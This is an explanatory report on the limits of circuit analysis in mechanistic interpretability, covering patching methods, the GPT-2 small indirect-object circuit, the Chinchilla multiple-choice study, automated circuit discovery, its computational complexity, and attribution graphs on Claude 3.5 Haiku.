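# Limits of circuit analysis for frontier AI models: scale, training dynamics and predicting circuits in new models

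## What a circuit is and how one is found and tested

Circuit analysis explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A researcher picks one behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", finds the small set of parts that produce it, and works out what each contributes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another, until its predictions are good. Reverse engineering is needed because people design the training procedure but don't decide what any particular weight should mean.

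Researchers developed the method on image classifiers around 2020. They now mostly study transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many hope to explain frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the text it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the model makes that token as the next one. Between input and logits, each position carries a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that researchers call the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds to it:

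*stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block*

At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. The additive form matters for circuit analysis because it lets researchers examine what each part added to the sum.

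An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the current position's stream. One set of the head's parameters determines these weights, and a separate set determines what information is moved. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

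A transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the current one, as when "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. Predictions that go beyond such token pairs depend on attention heads and MLP blocks. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers of them.

### The definition of a circuit, and how it loosened

The term "circuit" comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. The paper defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input), and in the simplest case a single neuron. One example is a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, so the weights show how it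 recognises a car.

Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understood a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights would do. They went further with neurons that detect curves, setting all the weights of a replacement by hand to follow their account of the algorithm. The replacement behaved much like the trained neurons.

Elhage and colleagues applied the idea to very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. In these models, a circuit is a path from input tokens through one or more attention heads to the logits, and its effect can be calculated by multiplying the weights along the path. The method can explain some odd mistakes. For example, a single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because separate matrices determine which tokens it attends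 to and which tokens it makes more likely. Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLP blocks a major weakness and said they had had much less success in understanding those blocks.

As researchers moved to larger models, they began to use the word "circuit" more loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observed that much of the literature treats a circuit as "a collection of model components" responsible for a behaviour, usually without claiming that the collection is the smallest possible. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, treat it as a sparse subgraph of the model, whose nodes are commonly attention heads and entire MLP blocks. Finding a circuit in this looser sense shows where a behaviour happens but may not explain how, since a whole MLP block can count as one node even if its inner workings are unexplained.

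Circuits also differ in how much behaviour they are meant to explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the components behind a capability, judged over a whole dataset of prompts, from work that traces how features interact to produce the output on one prompt. An accurate account of how a model produces one output may leave most of the capability unexplained.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

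Most searches for circuits in language models rely on activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In a third run, also on the corrupted prompt, the researcher overwrites the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

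If the output swings from "Rome" towards "Paris", that head carries information about which landmark the prompt names. To measure the swing, researchers often take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" and rescale it:

*patching effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)*

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch, the head scores 0.5. Repeating the third run for every head and MLP block shows where the relevant information is.

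The map depends on the choice of prompts. Patching detects only what differs between the prompts, so in this example it misses the parts that handle English grammar or indicate that a place name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model stores the language of the text.

A published circuit depends partly on experimental choices, including how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested a published hypothesis that models recall facts in their early-to-middle MLP blocks. They restored five adjacent MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they had corrupted a landmark's name with random noise, but that peak no longer stood out when they had swapped in another landmark's name. Across different group sizes, peaks were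 two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. They suspected that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and recommended swapping names instead. The two methods also identified different attention heads on a task about who receives an object in a sentence.

### Attribution patching, a cheaper approximation

Every patch requires its own forward pass, a full run of the model from input to output. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion candidates for patching in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. They treated each neuron at each position as a separate component. Averaging over many pairs of prompts multiplies the number of passes.

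Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects with a gradient instead. The gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if one nudged an activation slightly. One backward pass, the same operation that networks use in training, yields this rate for every activation at once. The estimate for any component is then

*estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the score*

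summed over the numbers that make up the activation. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients, after which each additional component costs only a multiplication. Nanda worked out the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the computing time of about four, some 30,000 times less. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to the connections between components, and so made the search for whole circuits cheap as well.

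The saving depends on assuming that the score changes linearly with the patch. Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which this assumption can hide important components. First, an attention weight may already be so close to its maximum that a small change to the activation barely affects it. The gradient is then near zero, even though replacing the whole activation would shift the head's attention elsewhere. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so a slight error in either can make the estimate far smaller than the true value.

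More recent work traces most of the error to parts of the network after the patched component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component. The two were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based on the component alone could not work. But the errors follow patterns. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On prompts that ask for facts, corrections learned from a few exact patches cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

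Researchers therefore tend to screen components with attribution patching first, then confirm the highest-ranked ones with exact patches. This removes false positives, but researchers are unlikely to check components that the screen wrongly ranks near the bottom, so they can still miss important ones.

### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

A candidate circuit has to be necessary, meaning that removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. For single components, researchers test sufficiency by copying clean activations into a corrupted run to see whether this restores the behaviour, and necessity by copying corrupted activations into a clean run to see whether this damages it.

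The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda showed with an imaginary component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, but breaking A in a clean run destroys the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, and breaking A does no harm because B is still intact. A tutorial in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, states that an unchanged output means the relevant information lies elsewhere. The example shows that this inference can fail, since A may hold half of the information C needs.

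Real models contain such spare parts. When researchers disable certain heads, backup heads that normally contribute little partly compensate. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a test of necessity would have detected only the remaining 30% or so.

To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. Ablating a component means replacing its activations with zeros, averages or values from corrupted prompts. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate the circuit itself. This second test needs a control, because removing any sizeable part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a random set of components outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads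 and MLP blocks. Neither test shows that the circuit is the smallest possible, or that it explains the model's behaviour on prompts unlike those in the experiment.

### Superposition and the move to learned features

All of these methods need units to patch. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons less suitable as units than they first seemed. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can read separately.

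The car detector suggested a cause. In the layer after the one with the dedicated car neuron, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it saves space. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons. The features interfere only slightly if few of them are active together, as with cars and dogs, which seldom appear in the same picture.

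If that is right, the proper units of a circuit are directions that span multiple neurons. From 2022, the AI company Anthropic looked for ways to find these directions in a series of studies listed in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Its main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. The company reported interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Later tools, such as cross-layer transcoders, also approximate the computation of MLP blocks.

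Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where no superposition exists. Researchers still dispute how much superposition affects the neurons of very large models.

### Universality and the questions that remain

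*Zoom In* claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims deliberately speculative, and described their evidence for the third, the universality hypothesis, as anecdotal. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four families of image classifier (AlexNet, Inception, VGG and ResNet). Establishing that circuits recur, they wrote, would require finding the same features over several layers of several models and showing that the same weights connect them.

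Barez and colleagues distinguish weak and strong forms of the universality hypothesis and judge the weak form better supported. Weak universality holds that models learn the same algorithms, perhaps encoded differently, while strong universality holds that their internal representations also converge.

Circuit analysis raises three questions about frontier models. The first is how much of a large model's computation circuits can explain. Even complete access to a circuit may not be enough to understand it. Elhage and colleagues reduced a one-layer transformer to tables of how tokens affect one another, which left no algorithmic mystery, but a single head's table had about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind. The second question is how training produces circuits, since patching a finished model reveals a mechanism but not when or why it formed. The third question is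 whether anyone can predict the circuits of a model nobody has examined. Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new network. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year.

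## From GPT-2 small to Chinchilla: repeating a hand analysis at 70 billion parameters

Two analyses done largely by hand, one of GPT-2 small in 2022 and one of Chinchilla in 2023, show how the work of finding and explaining a circuit changes with model size. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, and Chinchilla is about 600 times as large.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object. To find it, one can list the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

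The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen later component. They took the replacement values from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued towards the input.

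In the example sentence, the process starts at the second "John", where *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* supply a similar signal. They normally find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, but here their output mainly marks that the name occurred earlier and where. *Previous token heads* support the induction heads by copying information about a name to the position just after it.

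At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this signal from the second "John". They change the queries of three *name mover heads*, so that those heads attend less to either "John" and mainly to "Mary", which raises the logit for "Mary". Two *negative name mover heads* lower it. Wang and colleagues speculated that these help the model hedge, which would reduce the training penalty for mistakes.

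The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. To test it, the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. The lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. But every MLP block kept running during this test, and the analysis does not explain what those blocks contribute. The model still performed well after the removal of any single block other than the first, but it could not do the task after the removal of all the blocks other than the first.

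The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before John's gift made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads behave differently on these sentences, which their analysis does not cover.

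They compared their detailed study of one narrow task to biologists' work on a model organism. Other researchers have since looked for the same circuit in the Pythia family of open models and tracked it through later training of OLMo-2-1B.

### Backup heads

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The lead dropped by only 5% because other heads had taken over the job. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as *backup name mover heads*. Before the removal, four of the eight closely resembled ordinary name movers, and the rest behaved in various other ways. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that still work without them.

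Backups make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues proposed that a complete circuit should still match the model after researchers remove the same heads from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they sampled some. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched step by step for the most damaging subsets, they found some for which the circuit's lead differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

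A simpler circuit, without the backups or the negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the whole model's lead, while the full 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit matched the model better despite omitting heads that the model demonstrably uses, so closely matching a model's behaviour is weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later showed why standard searches miss such heads. It proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part when researchers measure each part separately in the intact model. Its method removes the name movers first, then ranks every other head by how much its importance has grown. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about two-thirds for the best score taken from the intact model. The method works only if researchers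 already know which primary heads to remove.

Single-head patching can reverse the ranking of heads by importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that the method gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14, because the backups compensated whenever a main head failed. When they held later components at their original values to prevent this, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

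### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose a task that smaller models in the same family could not do. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to accounting. When a model had to answer with a letter from A to D, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about what guessing would give, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. The researchers studied how the large model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, but not how it knows which answer is right.

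Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. Finding the ones that act directly on the output was still cheap, because the residual stream is a sum. Multiplying a component's output by the matrix that turns the stream into logits gives its direct contribution to each letter, and a single run of the model supplies the outputs of every component. Lieberum and colleagues then calculated

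*net direct effect = contribution to the correct letter − average contribution to A, B, C and D*

and averaged it over 128 questions. Just 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

The 80% is a share of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. It leaves out components that work against that letter and those that act only through other components, so it is not comparable with the 87% for GPT-2 small.

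Suppose option C is correct. *Content gatherer heads* attend from the final position of the prompt to the text of option C and bring information about it back to that position. *Correct letter heads* use that information to attend to the label "C", and then raise the logit of "C". Later *amplification heads* seem to strengthen the result. Some of the other heads attend to one fixed letter whichever answer is right, and some attend about equally to all four. Lieberum and colleagues stressed that they had not confirmed every link in this account. They also treated each MLP block as one unit, without examining the neurons inside it. Most of the 13 blocks favoured one or two letters.

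The two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually and let the rest of the model respond. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this discrepancy. They suspected that backup behaviour was distorting other results from single-component patching.

### Changing the answer labels

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the correct letter heads represent. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and attends most where the two match best. The researchers could compress the correct letter heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four separate clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron.

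The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that the query for option C would mean "third item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options or deleting the introduction to the prompt made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error) that they should have recovered. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

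The test with random letters is a more serious problem for the explanation than the test with numbers, because Chinchilla did poorly with numbered options even without any intervention, which left little successful behaviour to explain. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use a partly general representation of list position together with something specific to the letters A to D. They wrote the algorithm as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names were correct only to a first approximation. A more accurate description would have required going back to the vectors and matrices, which are much harder to reason about.

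The study shows that explaining the parts of a circuit takes work beyond finding them. Lieberum and colleagues used established methods to identify 45 important components in a model far larger than GPT-2 small, but their explanation of the best-studied heads held only for prompts close to the ones they started with. They called their results relatively noisy and at times contradictory, and the manual work very labour-intensive.

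### Automated searches for the parts

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the units, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. ACDC starts with all the connections between those units and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along one connection with its value from a corrupted prompt, then measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original model's. It deletes the connection if

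*distance after removal − distance before removal < τ*

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold yields a smaller circuit.

The researchers tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

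ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and on how the researchers measured performance, and in one case on the order in which it tested the connections. Order can matter when connections are redundant. If connections A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, deleting A does no harm while B remains, so ACDC removes A and then has to keep B. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead.

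ACDC also tests connections one at a time, which requires a lot of computation in large models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that, on modular arithmetic, ACDC took 39 minutes on GPT-2 small and ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's hierarchical method took about eight hours on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and returned 347 components, which preserved 82% of the behaviour, compared with 97% in GPT-2 small.

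Most of ACDC's other successors avoid testing connections individually. Some use attribution patching or refinements of it. Others use gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, an approach that had been applied to a 13-billion-parameter model by 2024, according to the review in Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Yin and colleagues record activations and use regression to estimate which components depend on which others. Their method needs little enough computation to use on the large dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders produce, and they applied it to models of up to 9 billion parameters. It identifies the strongest dependencies but does not measure the causal effect of each connection.

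*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns an importance score for every component or connection. Each training step picks a circuit size at random, keeps the highest-scoring parts, replaces most of the signal from the others with values from another prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. One training run therefore ranks parts for circuits of every size. The method ranked first on the circuit-finding track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

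That lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method whose circuits matched the full model exactly at every size would score about 1. A method scores higher when its partial circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which Arora and colleagues themselves list as a flaw in the metric. On a measure that penalises this overshooting, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method scored 9.1 out of 12, and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also showed that two reasonable ways of summarising the same results can rank two circuits in opposite orders.

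Search has nevertheless become much faster. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method took at most 16 minutes per task, while patching every head individually took up to 97 minutes. But the largest model in the benchmark has only 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Chinchilla. Researchers also keep returning to a small set of tasks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, attributes this to the difficulty of constructing suitable pairs of prompts, which faster search still requires.

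### Automated explanations of the parts

ACDC produces a diagram of connected components, but a researcher still has to work out what each one does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried to automate this step too. They gave the components of six published circuits to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. The largest circuit had 64 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments and examined attention patterns, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another model then compared the agent's descriptions with those of the original researchers.

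The agent's explanations were competitive with the published ones but usually did not match them fully. A simpler system did about as well by reading a fixed set of experimental results and answering once. These scores are hard to interpret, because Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their functions from memory. Memory did not fully explain the scores, since both systems did much worse when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise. But a test on published circuits cannot show how well an agent would explain an unfamiliar one.

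The human explanations were not always a reliable standard either. One attention head, published as a "previous token head", attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time across 150 ordinary texts. As with Chinchilla's correct letter heads, the description came from a narrow set of prompts and did not hold more widely.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should have little effect, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On the indirect-object circuit, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, while the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random ones −0.28. The test can show that heads belong together, but the description of what they do could still be wrong.

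### How hard circuit finding is in the worst case

Some of the difficulty of search may be inherent in the problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of a network, regardless of the algorithm. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network in a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated each neuron as a unit.

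One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network on one input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one can be much harder because a network with *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible subsets of them.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless all such problems are also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve it for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, or when a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable. It is thought to be harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains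 why some circuits pass tests on one dataset and fail on others.

One easier version of the problem is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron whose removal would break it. An efficient algorithm can always find such a circuit, though the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to this easier problem, which would explain why it often finds something useful but doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit. Testing for redundancy, by checking whether a behaviour survives every possible removal from a chosen group of neurons, can also be manageable when the group is small. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the group, but not with the size of the network.

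Assuming the standard conjecture holds, these results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, but they do not show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse. A worst-case proof needs only some difficult networks to exist, and training may rarely produce them. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, such as finding values that make a long logical formula true. The single-input version of circuit finding can be translated into that problem, so existing software for solving it might help. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but judge that the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

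Adolfi and colleagues also define a circuit more strictly than researchers usually do in practice. Their definition requires the circuit to give the same output as the network, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted one that kept 87% of a logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing approximate outputs would make the search easier. Researchers can also reduce the number of combinations by treating whole heads and MLP blocks as units. The proofs concern only the search for a circuit, and in Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to work out what the correct letter heads represent than to find them.

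## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku: how much of the computation they capture

The Chinchilla study treated each MLP block as one unit. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for looking inside these blocks. It trains a second network, made of more readable parts, to imitate the MLP blocks, then graphs how those parts influenced one token of the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and measured its accuracy, largely on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Both papers call Haiku a frontier model, though it was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

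### Training a readable substitute for the MLP blocks

A transcoder learns to produce the same output as an MLP block from the same input. It has many more internal units, called features, than the block has neurons, and training penalises it for using many of them at once. A sparse autoencoder also yields features, but it only reconstructs a set of activations and does not show how the model computed them. Because a transcoder replaces the block's computation, researchers can trace the influence of one feature on another without going through the block's neurons.

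Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

*imitated MLP output at layer L = sum of what the active features of layers 1 to L write to layer L*

Training minimises the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active.

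Cross-layer transcoders make the resulting graphs shorter because their features write to several layers. Models often strengthen the same concept in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active on any one token. Their normalised reconstruction errors, which would be zero for a perfect copy, were about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of all its MLP blocks. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts,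 which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and each model needs its own. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. The second estimate is 18 times the first for a model 4.5 times as large, because the larger model's transcoder would also have more features and train on more text. Haiku's transcoder had six times as many features as that larger transcoder and trained on about five times as many tokens.

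### Building and pruning a graph for one token

Since the replacement model gets many tokens wrong, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position), and the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream. They then add the differences back as constants and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the constants would make up for any error in them.

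Holding the attention patterns and rescaling fixed makes the remaining interactions simple. The input to each feature is now a sum of separate contributions from earlier parts, and each contribution becomes an edge, or arrow, in the attribution graph:

*edge from A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B*

If A has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, A adds 1 to B's input. The graph contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which represent the differences that the researchers added back. An error node can influence other nodes but has no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

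Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path from a node to the output and add up the products to get the node's influence score. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then, among the remaining edges, those responsible for about 98% of the influence. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

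A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. A researcher labels each feature by looking at texts that activate it, and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found signs that it uses both a two-step inference, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, which bypass Texas.

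The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They had fixed the feature labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the group that promotes capitals largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed that group instead, Haiku completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

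They then took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered the original question about Dallas with "Sacramento". This suggests that the Texas features played a part in the original answer. The researchers made similar swaps with other places, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention for places that weren't US states.

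To change an output in these interventions, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero was not enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiment therefore supports an intermediate "Texas" step, but it does not show that Haiku uses only the features in the diagram.

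### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph its features explain. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back through features to the tokens of the prompt. The remainder starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming edges that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

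Suppose an output takes 0.7 of its influence from one feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature takes 0.6 of its own influence from the input and 0.4 from another error node. The only path from input to output that avoids error nodes has a strength of

*0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42*

so the replacement score is 0.42. The other 0.58 comes from error nodes, 0.3 directly and 0.28 through the feature. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7:

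*(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.66*

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts each explained step, even on a path that later ends in an error node. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back, so gaps compound along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at each of three successive steps, only about 51% of the influence counts.

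The researchers reported a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for a sample graph, whose prompt ends "interviews are available via" and continues with "telephone". With ordinary transcoders, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

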